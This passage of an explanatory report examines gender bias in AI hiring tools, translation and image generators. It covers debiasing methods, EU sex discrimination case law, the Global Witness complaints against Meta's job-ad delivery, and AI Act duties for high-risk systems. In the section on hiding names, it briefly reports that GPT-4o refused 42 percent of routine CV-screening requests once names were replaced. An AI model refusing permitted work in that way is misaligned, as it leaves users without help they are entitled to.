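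After the edit, scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small but by 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B, a Google model. The share of candidates Gemma 3 12B accepted rose from 53.5 to 67.0 percent. Even if the edit had raised the acceptance rate for half the candidates by 12 points, the overall rate would have risen by only 6, so the edit probably made this model more lenient in general. An employer would have to check for that separately, because a test that only compares women with men would not detect it.

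This is the most promising result for hiring, but the real CVs were all from information technology and the prompts contained no detailed job descriptions. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) used a related method on a smaller Gemma model and cut its racial bias by only 37 to 57 percent. Changing the prompt's format could change how the model represented race. Only someone with access to the model's internals can make such an edit, which includes OpenAI or anyone running an open model, but not a firm that sends CVs to a commercial model over the internet.

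### Hiding names

A CV tool can delete names before the model sees them. In the Japanese study, this removed 0.135 points of women's 0.139-point advantage. The result was almost inevitable, because the CVs in each pair were identical apart from the name. These figures also exclude GPT-4o, which refused 42 percent of the requests after the filter replaced the name with a marker for a private person.

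Real CVs contain clues to gender besides the name. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 variants of 100 nameless CVs for Singapore by changing details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. Models could infer gender from the hobbies and activities, and they favoured CVs with details typical of Chinese and white men. Asking the models to explain their decisions sometimes increased the bias. Most name-swap tests of recent models, however, found a preference for women, so a model may react differently to a woman's name than to a hobby associated with women.

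AI can also add clues to a person's gender. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), Leininger, Veit and colleagues had several models write German CVs from 30 real job-matching profiles, using 40 different names for each profile. They then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple program could still classify the CVs as written for a woman or a man, with an accuracy of 82.5 percent for ChatGPT, 87.7 percent for Gemini and 67.0 percent for a mid-sized Qwen model.

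The main clue was the gender-neutral word *Fachkraft* ("specialist"), which the models used more often for women. For men, ChatGPT more often used the gendered form *Fachmann*, and Gemini preferred *Profi*. Replacing all three words with a single word would remove the strongest clue, but a developer would have to find such words for each model and language. Applicants can avoid the problem more easily by leaving their name out when they ask a chatbot to write a CV. The study did not test whether the clues affect who gets hired.

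### Offering both translations

Developers of translation systems can often avoid gender guesses by offering more than one translation. Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, trained systems to produce every grammatically correct version when the source text doesn't specify gender, such as both the masculine and feminine Spanish words for "the nurse". Their method covers five language pairs and adds no computing time during translation. Google Translate has offered both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for the Turkish *o bir doktor*.

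This works when a user can choose between versions, but film subtitles and automatically translated shop pages can show only one. A text that mentions ten people of unstated gender has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible gender combinations, so the user must be able to choose for each person separately. The system must also detect that the gender is unstated instead of defaulting to the masculine.

### When a fix removes too much

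Many fixes teach a model to treat women and men alike, even where a difference is real and relevant. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) presents 16,000 questions about social groups, half of which have a correct answer that depends on recognising a difference. Two models that scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on standard bias tests rarely reached 0.75 on these questions. Instructions to be unbiased made the results worse in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would deny it after being told to be unbiased.

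A later study, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), suggests that models can often identify the difference but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. Asking ten models whether a relevant difference exists before asking for a decision improved their results on four tests.

In medicine, ignoring sex can harm patients, as when doctors miss heart attacks in women. Models are inconsistent about when sex matters. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) had models answer as a woman or as a man and asked whether the patient's gender was relevant to each case. A small Llama model labelled it relevant in 23.1 percent of heart cases when answering as a woman and 30.8 percent when answering as a man. In one set of answers on lung cases, gender was labelled necessary in 44.4 percent of cases but relevant in only 22.2 percent, which is contradictory because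 anything necessary to a case is also relevant to it.

Letting a model decline to state the patient's sex is not enough either. According to *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), models with this option labelled patients as male or female less often, but differences in their diagnoses remained.

The best-known overcorrection came from Google, whose Gemini chatbot produced images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers in February 2024. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Google switched off images of people that month and began restoring them in August with a new image model, Imagen 3. The case was mainly about race, but the same mistake is easy to make with gender. A rule that adds women to every group picture would improve Scheele's picture of ministers but make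 a picture of Churchill, Roosevelt and Stalin at Yalta inaccurate.

Hiring models can also overcorrect, and the many small preferences for women in name-swap tests may be an example. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that some models favoured non-white candidates when the job advertisement used inclusive language, while some penalised them when it stressed "cultural fit". A correction that always pushes in one direction would therefore make some cases worse.

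### Other languages and longer conversations

Fixes made in English carry over to other European languages, but unevenly and with side effects. In the experiments by Neplenbroek and colleagues, English training also reduced bias in other languages, though less so in those with little training data, such as Maltese and Catalan. Whenever the transfer worked, the models' command of the other languages got worse. In one example, a Llama model trained in English to avoid abusive language stopped replying abusively to a German prompt, but also stopped replying in German. The researchers recommend training against bias in the language that people will use.

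Debiasing may work better when it is applied to a representation that several languages share. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, built one from parallel transcripts of TED talks in English, French, German and Dutch. Two existing debiasing methods worked better on this representation than on the model's own vectors, and they also transferred better between the languages. Tests for bias need adapting too. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025), a study of Maltese, points out that tests designed for English treat any link between gender and a profession as bias, but in many languages the word for the profession is itself masculine or feminine.

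Most of these experiments used a single question and answer. *FairMT-Bench* (2024) found that bias generally increased over the course of a conversation, with a sharp rise in the last turn, but some of its conversations steered the model towards bias at a set point. *DyMT-ESB* (2026) avoided this and found that long runs of biased answers were fairly rare, though bias could return after an unbiased answer. A developer who tests only the first reply, or stops testing at the first unbiased one, could therefore miss bias that appears later.

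### What can a legal duty ask for?

The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to look for bias and correct it. No developer could show that it complied with a law requiring a model without stereotypes, because an association can remain in areas the tests don't cover. A law can more realistically require that measured gender differences be small in a particular use. For a CV tool, this means testing it with real job advertisements, company details and selection rates, in every language the provider sells it in. The provider should also check whether the correction has made the tool less accurate or changed how many people it accepts, and repeat the tests whenever the model or the instructions change.

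*Breaking Down Bias* (2025) argues that if no fix works across different tasks, liability may be more effective if it falls on the deployer, who knows what the model is for. The study is about racial bias and removing parts of a model, but the hiring experiments support its premise, since the same instructions worked in one setting and failed in another. But an employer who buys a CV tool can't edit the model, though it can test the tool on its own vacancies. The firm that built the tool can hide names or switch to another model, and if it runs an open model, it can also edit the activations. A duty to correct bias will achieve most if it requires each of them to take the steps within its power.

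## When does a stereotyped output break EU sex discrimination law?

EU sex discrimination law already applies to AI systems, regardless of what the AI Act adds in December 2027. A stereotyped output leads to a breach when a company or public body acts on it and as a result treats someone worse because of sex, or puts one sex at a disadvantage without good reason. This must also happen in an area the law covers, mainly work and the supply of goods and services. Most sexist stories and pictures don't meet all these conditions, so they don't break this law.

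### The laws and whom they bind

The highest-ranking rules are in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 21 forbids discrimination on grounds such as sex, and Article 23 requires equality between women and men in all areas. But the Charter binds only EU institutions, and member states when they are implementing EU law. In *Egenberger* (2018), a case about religion, the Court of Justice of the European Union still let a job applicant rely on Article 21 against a private employer, because an EU directive already covered the dispute. The Charter therefore mainly strengthens existing claims.

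Most of the detail is in two directives. Directive 2006/54 covers work, including recruitment, promotion, pay and vocational training. Directive 2004/113 covers goods and services offered to the public, such as loans, insurance and rented flats. Neither is about software, but an employer who rejects a woman because of her sex breaks the rules whether or not the employer uses software. *Collectief procederen tegen algoritmische discriminatie*, a Dutch article on collective lawsuits, likewise places algorithmic discrimination within existing equal treatment law. In slides for a course on EU gender equality law, Luetz (2026) highlights Articles 2 (definitions), 14 (the ban on discrimination) and 19 (the burden of proof) of Directive 2006/54.

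National laws can also protect people more widely than these directives require.

### Direct discrimination

To decide whether direct discrimination occurred, a court compares a person's treatment with how another "is, has been or would be" treated in a comparable situation. The words "would be" allow a comparison with a hypothetical person, and a name-swap test provides something close to that. If a CV tool rejects Anna but accepts an identical application from Andreas, an employer who follows it has treated Anna less favourably because of her sex.

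The law sets no minimum size for the difference in treatment. GPT-3.5's preference for men looked small in the test by Gao and colleagues, but the model rejected 1,750 women whose male counterparts got an interview. In real recruitment, each of these women could have had a claim, and so could the 827 men who were rejected while their female counterparts got an interview.

Employers have few ways to justify direct discrimination. They may require one sex if the job genuinely calls for it, as with some acting roles. Countries may also allow positive action for an under-represented sex. In *Marschall* (1997), the Court accepted a rule preferring equally qualified women where women were under-represented, as long as the employer also considered each man's individual circumstances. The slight preference for women in many language models is unlikely to qualify as positive action, because nobody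 adopted it to correct an imbalance.

An employer can't escape liability by blaming the software. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch training centre refused to hire a pregnant woman because its insurer would not reimburse the cost of her maternity leave. The Court held that this was direct sex discrimination and that she did not have to prove the centre was at fault. The centre's reason for refusing her came from another company's rules, as it would if an employer relied on a CV tool it had bought.

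In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), a German company advertised for an *Assistentin*, a female assistant, and a man who had applied without success sued. The Court ruled that a country could cap compensation at three months' salary only for applicants who would not have got the job even without the discrimination, and that the employer had to prove this. A language model writing a job advertisement in German could easily make the same mistake as the company, because it has to choose a form of the job title.

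Software can also carry out discrimination that people intend. Boursorama's *Ni femmes, ni profils "exotiques"* (2026) reports that former employees accuse a start-up in Alsace of developing recruitment software that excludes women, older people and people of African origin. The start-up disputes this. If the accusation is true, an employer who used the software would have discriminated directly. An employer who ordered the exclusion would also have broken the law, because Directive 2006/54 treats an instruction to discriminate as discrimination.

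### Accurate statistics are not a defence

Directive 2004/113 used to let countries allow different insurance premiums for women and men where reliable data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Women often paid less for car insurance, for example, because they had fewer serious accidents on average. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged the exception, and in 2011 the Court struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012.

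The Court's reasoning in *Test-Achats* was fairly narrow. The directive aimed at equal premiums, so it was inconsistent to let countries depart from that aim without a time limit. The Court did not ban all use of statistics about women and men. Insurers can still use factors that correlate with sex, such as a car's engine size, if these affect the risk in their own right. A credit model can use income, even though women earn less on average. But a bank can't give a woman a worse score because she is a woman.

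The Austrian employment service's model deducted points for care duties, but only from women. The service argued that its scores captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. In *Roca Álvarez* (2010), the Court rejected a Spanish rule that gave employed mothers time off to feed a baby but gave it to employed fathers only if the mother was also employed. It did so partly because the rule was liable to perpetuate the traditional division of roles. The ruling weakens the service's argument and makes a correlation in past data a poor excuse for counting care duties against a mother but not a father. But a woman would also have to show that the lower score led to worse treatment, and in the Austrian design it could lead to more support.

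### Neutral rules and their justification

A claim of indirect discrimination starts from the effect of a neutral rule on each sex. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 women and 10 of 100 equally qualified men had taken a career break. A CV tool that marks down career breaks affects four times as many women as men, even if its data doesn't include anyone's sex.

The employer must then show that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Finding people with up-to-date skills is a legitimate aim. Marking applicants down for career breaks is appropriate only if people who have taken one tend to have skills that are less up to date. Even then, it isn't necessary if a short skills test would work as well and disadvantage fewer women.

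In that example, the employer would probably fail at the second step. The managers had ignored career breaks when they hired people, and the model penalised those breaks only because they were a proxy for sex. An employer who can say only that the model found a pattern has not explained why the pattern matters for the job.

### Who has to prove it?

A rejected applicant usually can't see how the tool works or how it scored anyone else. Article 19 of Directive 2006/54 helps by shifting the burden of proof. She must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, which is hard without that information, but the employer must then prove that there was none. Directive 2004/113 has the same rule.

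*Danfoss* (1989) is the most useful precedent on opaque systems. The Danish company Danfoss paid the same basic wage to everyone in a grade but added supplements for qualities such as flexibility, and employees could not tell how it calculated them. Among 157 workers, men earned on average 6.85 percent more than women. The Court held that when a pay system totally lacks transparency, the employer must prove that it does not discriminate if a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees.

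A hiring model that gives women lower average scores, and that nobody can explain, would be similar to the pay system in Danfoss. The comparison is imperfect because the Danfoss workers were in the same pay grades, while job applicants may have very different qualifications. A court might want figures for women and men with similar CVs before it shifted the burden of proof. The Danfoss principle is a closer fit for software that sets pay or bonuses.

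The woman must also obtain the figures, and *Meister* (2012) shows how little an applicant can demand. Galina Meister, a software developer of Russian origin, applied twice to a German company that was advertising for someone with her qualifications. It rejected her both times without an interview and without telling her whether it had hired anyone else. The Court ruled that EU law gave her no right to that information. But in deciding whether to presume discrimination, a national court could consider the company's complete refusal of access and the fact that it did not dispute her qualifications. An employer who refuses to disclose anything about a CV tool would therefore take a legal risk, though the refusal alone may not be enough for a presumption.

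An applicant who can use the same tool could resubmit her CV under a man's name. If the result changes consistently over several attempts, she has strong evidence. Few applicants will have this access. *Collectief procederen tegen algoritmische discriminatie* considers how collective action can help with proof. A trade union that collects results from hundreds of applicants can find a difference that would not be visible from a single rejection.

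The EU's Pay Transparency Directive (2023/970), which member states had to put into national law by 7 June 2026, goes further than *Danfoss*. An employer that has not met its duties to disclose pay information must prove that it did not discriminate, unless the failure was clearly unintentional and minor. The worker doesn't first have to produce average pay figures for a large group.

### The Facebook job advertisements

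The campaign group Global Witness gathered its evidence by paying Facebook to show real job advertisements in France, the Netherlands, Ireland, the United Kingdom, India and South Africa. The vacancies came from the job site Indeed, and the group used gender-neutral pictures and wording, as Berty Bannor of the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann explained in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026).

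Facebook requires advertisers to choose an objective, and Global Witness chose the one that directs advertisements to the users most likely to click on the link. Its only other requirement was that viewers be adults who lived in the country or had recently been there, according to Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023). Facebook's algorithm decided which of these people saw each advertisement. Global Witness then read the results from Ad Manager, Facebook's tool for advertisers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*.

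The table combines results from this research and from an earlier test in the United Kingdom. Where the published figure is for men, the table gives the remainder.

| Country | Job advertised | Women among the viewers |
|---|---|---|
| France | Mechanic | 6% |
| France | Pilot | 25% |
| France | Psychologist | 88% |
| France | Preschool teacher | 93% |
| Netherlands | Chef | 21% |
| Netherlands | Receptionist | 97% |
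| United Kingdom (2021) | Mechanic | 4% |
| United Kingdom (2021) | Nursery nurse | 95% |

Ekklesia reported that, across the six countries, men made up 90.9 percent of the people who saw the mechanic advertisements and women made up 78.6 percent of those who saw the preschool teacher advertisements. The settings were the same for each job, so these differences can't simply reflect how many women and men use Facebook. But unlike a name-swap test, the research did not isolate sex as the cause. The algorithm may have relied on interests or past clicks that differ between women and men. Relying on these would not in itself be a defence in a case of indirect discrimination, because the disadvantage counts even if the rule never mentions sex.

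In June 2023, Global Witness, together with Bureau Clara Wichmann in the Netherlands and the Fondation des Femmes in France, filed two complaints to equality bodies and two to data protection authorities. Meta, Facebook's owner, replied that it did not let advertisers target job ads by gender. That does not answer the complaints, since Global Witness hadn't targeted either sex. According to Anadolu Ajansı, Meta also argued during the Dutch proceedings that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

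On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled against Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe. *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, a summary by the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, sets out the reasoning. The institute first found that showing job advertisements on Facebook is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta was responsible even though it wasn't the employer. It then found that the research raised a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. Finally, it held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and take measures to neutralise it, but hadn't shown that it did so.

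Meta had acknowledged that gender could be one of the data points in the algorithm. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains that the system learns from clicks, so without monitoring it can develop a biased profile of users and reinforce stereotypes. One could argue that using a person's gender in this way is direct discrimination. The finding of indirect discrimination had a practical advantage for the complainants, who could prove the effect without knowing how much weight the algorithm gave to gender. It also allowed Meta to try to justify the practice.

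Such a justification would have been difficult. Showing people advertisements that interest them is probably a legitimate aim, but the method must also be necessary. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that Meta had changed its algorithm for housing, job and credit advertisements in the United States after lawsuits there. This suggests Meta could have shown relevant advertisements in Europe with a smaller gap between women and men.

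The institute rejected the complaint about age, although Bannor said that the research had also found differences between age groups. The institute had already dealt with a biased algorithm in 2023, when the dating app Breeze suspected that its matching system disadvantaged people who weren't white. It concluded that Breeze had to prevent such discrimination (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*).

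France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that Meta's system treated users differently because of their gender and that this was indirect sex discrimination, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The Défenseur gave Meta three months, until January 2026, to fix the problem, but Meta rejected the ruling.

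Neither decision is binding. A Dutch court hearing the case would have to consider the institute's findings, as Dotto reports, but could disagree with them. If a company ignores a recommendation from the Défenseur, the Défenseur can issue an injunction that sets a deadline for action. If the company ignores that too, the Défenseur can publish a special report naming it, according to the Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026). A special report could embarrass Meta but not force it to change anything.

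In October 2026, Bannor described the Dutch decision as a precedent and the first time a big technology company in Europe had to answer under a country's equal treatment law. Anadolu Ajansı's account of the case mentions no later lawsuit or change to the algorithm. The case shows that outsiders can prove discrimination by an algorithm they can't inspect, but not yet that doing so leads a company to fix the algorithm.

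### Discrimination without a known victim

The complainants in the Facebook case were organisations. A woman who never saw the mechanic advertisement would have no reason to complain, because she wouldn't know it existed.

The Court dealt with a related problem in *Feryn* (2008), after a director of a Belgian garage door installer said publicly that the company would not hire immigrants because customers didn't want them in their homes. The Belgian equality body sued without naming anyone the company had rejected. The Court held that the statement itself was direct discrimination in recruitment, since it could strongly deter people from applying. To rebut the presumption that its hiring was discriminatory, the company had to show that its actual practice was different.

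*Feryn* was about ethnic origin, but the sex equality directives define direct discrimination in almost the same way. A company that publicly announced that its CV tool preferred men would be in much the same position. In most AI cases, however, the company promises equal treatment while its system's outputs differ by sex, and applicants who don't know this have not been deterred from applying. A court would have to extend the reasoning in *Feryn* from public statements to patterns in a system's outputs.

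EU law also lets each country decide whether an organisation can sue without an identified victim. Dutch law let Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann bring their complaint to the institute. A similar group elsewhere might have to find a woman who could show that she missed a particular vacancy.

### What the directives leave out

Directive 2004/113 expressly excludes the content of media and advertising. If a company uses an image generator to make an advertisement in which women clean and men manage, the directive doesn't apply to the picture. The Facebook case instead concerned who was shown an advertisement whose content was neutral. The Dutch institute could therefore treat the delivery of advertisements as a service, but it was applying Dutch law, and the Court of Justice could interpret the directive differently.

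Job advertisements are a partial exception, because Directive 2006/54 covers recruitment. An AI-written advertisement that asks for a man is unlawful unless the job requires one. An advertisement that only stresses leadership and toughness is much harder to challenge, even if those words put some women off.

EU law forbids racial discrimination in education, but the sex equality directives do not cover schools in general. An exam-scoring system that marked down Roma pupils because of their ethnic origin would therefore breach an EU equality directive, while one that marked down girls might breach only national law. Directive 2006/54 does cover vocational training, and in cases about nationality the Court has interpreted that term to include most university courses. Schoolgirls may therefore have less protection under EU equality law than women at university.

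EU law also treats medicine differently, and for a better reason. The preamble to Directive 2004/113 accepts that differences in healthcare are not discrimination if they result from physical differences between women and men. A diagnostic system can therefore look for different signs of a heart attack in women. If a system played down women's needs in written summaries, as Gemma did in Rickman's care study, and staff then gave women less help, a hospital would find that harder to defend.

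Salary advice is a borderline case. A chatbot open to the public is probably a service, so advising women to ask for less than equally qualified men could be less favourable treatment. But the chatbot's provider is not the employer, and Directive 2004/113 leaves employment matters to other EU laws. The directive also does not define media content. So it is uncertain whether a user who received the lower figure would have a claim.

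A stereotyped output can break the law without affecting anyone's job or pay if it amounts to harassment. Directive 2006/54 defines harassment as unwanted conduct related to a person's sex that violates their dignity and creates an intimidating, hostile or degrading environment. If employees make sexualised AI pictures of a colleague and pass them around the office, she may well have a claim. A children's story in which every animal is male, or Scheele's picture of ministers, is not aimed at anyone and is much less likely to count as harassment. Such outputs can still cause representational harm, but usually nobody has a legal claim.

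### Sex combined with another ground

Intersectional discrimination is discrimination based on a combination of characteristics. EU law handles it poorly. In *Parris* (2016), a man challenged a pension rule that he said disadvantaged him because of his age and sexual orientation together. The Court ruled that a combination of grounds could not create a new kind of discrimination if neither ground alone established discrimination.

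Comparing applicants by race alone can hide a disadvantage. In the CV scores measured by An, Huang and colleagues, the estimated chance of being hired, compared with white men, was 1.4 percentage points higher for white women, 1.7 points higher for Black women and 1.4 points lower for Black men. With equal numbers in each group, white applicants average 0.7 points above the white male baseline and Black applicants 0.15 points above it. The racial gap is only 0.55 points because Black women's advantage more than cancels out Black men's disadvantage.

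A lawyer can sometimes avoid this by choosing a different comparison. A Black man can compare himself with a white man who has the same CV, so that race is the only difference and the full 1.4 points are visible. This is harder with indirect discrimination, where a court may look at the effect of a rule on all women or on everyone of a certain ethnic origin. Meister also complained of discrimination based on sex, age and ethnic origin, and had to rely on three directives.

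The Pay Transparency Directive was a step forward because it expressly recognises discrimination based on sex combined with another protected ground. But it applies only to pay, so it would help with a biased bonus system and not with a biased CV tool.

### Stronger equality bodies

The two bodies in the Facebook case could investigate because their national laws already allowed it, but equality bodies' powers have varied widely across the EU. Two directives adopted in May 2024 set minimum standards. Directive 2024/1500 covers sex equality at work, and Directive 2024/1499 covers most other grounds and areas, including sex equality in goods and services. Member states had to put both into national law by 19 June 2026.

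Equality bodies must now be independent and have enough staff, money and technical resources. They must be able to open an inquiry when they suspect discrimination, and they must have effective access to the information they need. They also have the right to submit observations to a court, and each country must give them at least one of three further powers: to sue on behalf of victims, to support victims in their own lawsuits, or to sue in their own name in the public interest. The third would suit algorithmic discrimination best because it doesn't depend on a victim who knows what happened, but countries can choose another.

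The preambles mention AI specifically and call for resources to assess automated systems, which will require money as well as legal powers. The Défenseur des droits attempted more than 60,000 mediations in the cases it closed in 2025 and issued 268 formal decisions, on subjects ranging from residence permits to police conduct. A body with that workload can't easily audit every recruitment product on the market. The AI Act gives some authorities separate access to companies' documentation.

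Countries also remain free to choose whether an equality body issues binding decisions or non-binding opinions. If they choose opinions, they must set up suitable follow-up, such as requiring the company to report what it has done. A company in Meta's position might then have to respond, but it could still refuse to change its algorithm unless a court ordered it to.

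## What does the AI Act require for high-risk systems?

The AI Act's high-risk rules are meant to make companies look for bias before they sell a system, whereas sex discrimination law usually helps people only after they have lost a job or a service. From 2 December 2027, a firm that sells a tool for ranking CVs must examine its data for bias and reduce any it finds. An employer that uses the tool must tell applicants about it and have a competent person oversee it. But the firm assesses its own compliance, and most private employers don't have to assess the tool's effect on equality. The Act gives a rejected applicant a right to an explanation but not to compensation.

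To see how these duties fit together, suppose a software firm launches a tool in January 2028 that scores CVs and ranks applicants. A private haulage company buys it to help fill a manager's job. Anna, who took two years off to look after a child, applies, and the tool ranks her 40th out of 60. The company interviews the top ten. The July 2026 amendment changed many of the rules for such a tool. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the additions and deletions.

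### Is the tool high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 4 covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. It also covers systems intended for deciding on promotions or dismissals, and for assigning tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits. The CV tool is therefore on the list, and software that gives the best shifts to staff who accept work at short notice probably is too.

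A system's intended purpose depends largely on how its provider describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documents. Facebook's algorithm, which showed mechanic jobs mostly to men, delivers all kinds of ads, so Meta could argue that it is not intended for recruitment. That argument would be weaker if Meta offered employers a service specifically for job ads. No court has had to decide this, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet.

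An employer can become a provider without building an AI system. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If the haulage company used a general chatbot to rank CVs, it might therefore have to do the bias checks and paperwork itself, which few personnel departments could manage alone. The chatbot's maker would not have to help if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

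Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list if they pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they don't materially influence decisions. The system must also meet one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
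- it only prepares for an assessment.

A program that converts CVs into a single file format could qualify for the exemption. The exemption never covers profiling, so the ranking tool could not qualify. In data protection law, profiling means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as someone's performance at work.

A tool that summarises CVs for a recruiter is harder to classify. Its provider could call the task only preparatory, but a summary that plays down women's experience could influence who gets an interview. If the tool also evaluates the applicant, it is profiling and can't be exempt from the high-risk rules. The provider first decides whether the tool is exempt and must document that assessment, which an authority can request and overrule.

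Providers that rely on the exemption must also register the system in a public EU database. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement, but lawmakers kept a reduced version. According to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital and human rights groups including Amnesty International, the public entry no longer has to give the provider's reasons for claiming the exemption or list the countries where it sells the system.

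### What must the provider do?

Article 9 requires the firm to manage risks throughout the tool's life. It must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer sex discrimination, and reduce them through the tool's design as far as is technically feasible. Before selling the tool, the firm must test it against measures and thresholds it has set in advance. This prevents a firm from running ten bias tests and then choosing the one its tool passes. But the Act sets no thresholds itself, and the firm judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The draft European standard on bias, prEN 18283, is meant to give more detailed guidance.

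Article 10 covers the data the firm uses to train and test the tool. The firm must look for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the tool will assess. Amazon's ten years of CVs, most of them from men, would probably have failed this requirement. Article 10 also covers the firm's assumptions about what its data measure, such as the assumption that the people whom managers hired were the best candidates.

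These rules suit a tool trained on hiring records better than one built on a commercial language model. A small software firm can't inspect the text that OpenAI used for training. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the firm and its supplier on the information and technical access the firm needs, but doesn't expressly entitle the firm to the training data. The firm would have to rely mostly on testing the finished tool, which it should do anyway because the wording of its instructions to the model can also introduce bias.

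Article 15 covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after they are sold. For example, a CV tool might update itself every month using data on the people employers hired with its help. The developer must eliminate the risk that biased rankings feed back into the tool, or reduce it as far as possible. A developer that trains a new version each year on its customers' decisions must consider the same problem under Article 10.

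The firm must also give employers instructions that describe the tool's accuracy and any known circumstances that could put fundamental rights at risk. "When appropriate", the instructions must include the tool's performance for specific groups. Separate results for women and men seem clearly appropriate for a CV tool, but a reluctant firm could use the phrase to argue otherwise. Without those results, an employer can't easily compare products.

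### Who checks the provider's work?

Under Article 43, providers in every Annex III area except biometrics assess their own compliance, without an outside body, through a procedure called "internal control". The firm writes the technical documentation, declares that the tool complies, adds the CE marking also used on toys and electrical goods, and registers the tool in the EU database. An employer cannot tell from the marking how thoroughly the firm tested the tool.

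Self-assessment is cheaper than an audit, and a firm knows its own product best, but the firm also has a commercial interest in passing. New York City, by contrast, requires an independent auditor to test automated hiring tools for bias. The Commission could also require outside assessment of hiring tools without a new law from Parliament and the Council, but it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough qualified assessment bodies.

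The firm must keep the documentation for ten years so that authorities can check its work later. It must also monitor the tool after selling it, and correct or withdraw it if it doesn't comply with the Act. The firm must report any "serious incident" to the authorities, and the Act's definition of this term includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. If the tool leads an employer to break sex discrimination law, the firm may have to report this, as it would if the tool had injured somebody.

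### Using sensitive data to find bias

A tool can disadvantage women by marking down career breaks, and a name-swap test can miss this. To check for it, the firm needs real applications and information about the people who sent them.

Some of that information belongs to the special categories of personal data, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies to process unless an exception applies. Ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation are special categories, but sex is not. Article 4a of the amended Act lets companies process special-category data to detect and correct bias. A firm doesn't need this permission to count women and men, but may need it when a bias affects only some women or some men.

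Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs through the tool, and employers shortlist 200 of them.

| Applicants | Number | Shortlisted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 400 | 96 | 24% |
| Black women | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| White men | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Black men | 100 | 20 | 20% |

Comparing applicants by sex shows no gap, because employers shortlist 100 of the 500 women and 100 of the 500 men. Comparing them by ethnicity shows shortlisting rates of 22 and 12 percent, but not that the gap affects only women. To discover how badly Black women do, the firm needs to know both the sex and the ethnicity of each applicant.

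Article 4a also matters when information about sex overlaps with a special category. Pregnancy is health information, so a firm may need to rely on the article to check whether its tool penalises pregnant applicants. Information can also reveal a special category indirectly. In 2022, the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of a person's partner falls under the strict rules because it can reveal the person's sexual orientation.

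The processing must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and the firm must meet all six conditions in Article 4a as well as the usual GDPR rules. The table below is based on the text in Osborne Clarke.

| Condition | What the firm has to do |
|---|---|
| Other data would not work | Consider made-up or anonymised CVs first |
| Limits on re-use, and strong security | Replace names with codes, for example, and prevent other uses of the data |
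| Controlled access | Admit only authorised staff with a duty of confidentiality, and document their access |
| No access for other parties | Keep the data within the firm |
| Deletion | Delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the storage period ends, whichever comes first |
| Written reasons | Record why it needed these data and why other data would not work |

Two of these conditions could make testing harder. Read strictly, the ban on access by other parties would stop an employer that holds ethnicity data from passing it to the software firm, even if only the firm knows how to run the analysis, or to an outside auditor. Under the deletion rule, the firm may have to collect the data again if the bias returns after an update. But the conditions also protect job applicants, who could be seriously harmed if a list of their names with their ethnicity or sexual orientation leaked.

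The 2024 Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The amendment extended it to employers and other deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The European Parliament and Council explained that deployers can also cause bias, and that bias in other systems, such as tools that assess permit applications, can also restrict people's rights. The haulage company could therefore use ethnicity data to check how the tool ranks its applicants, and a chatbot's developer could use such data to test the chatbot.

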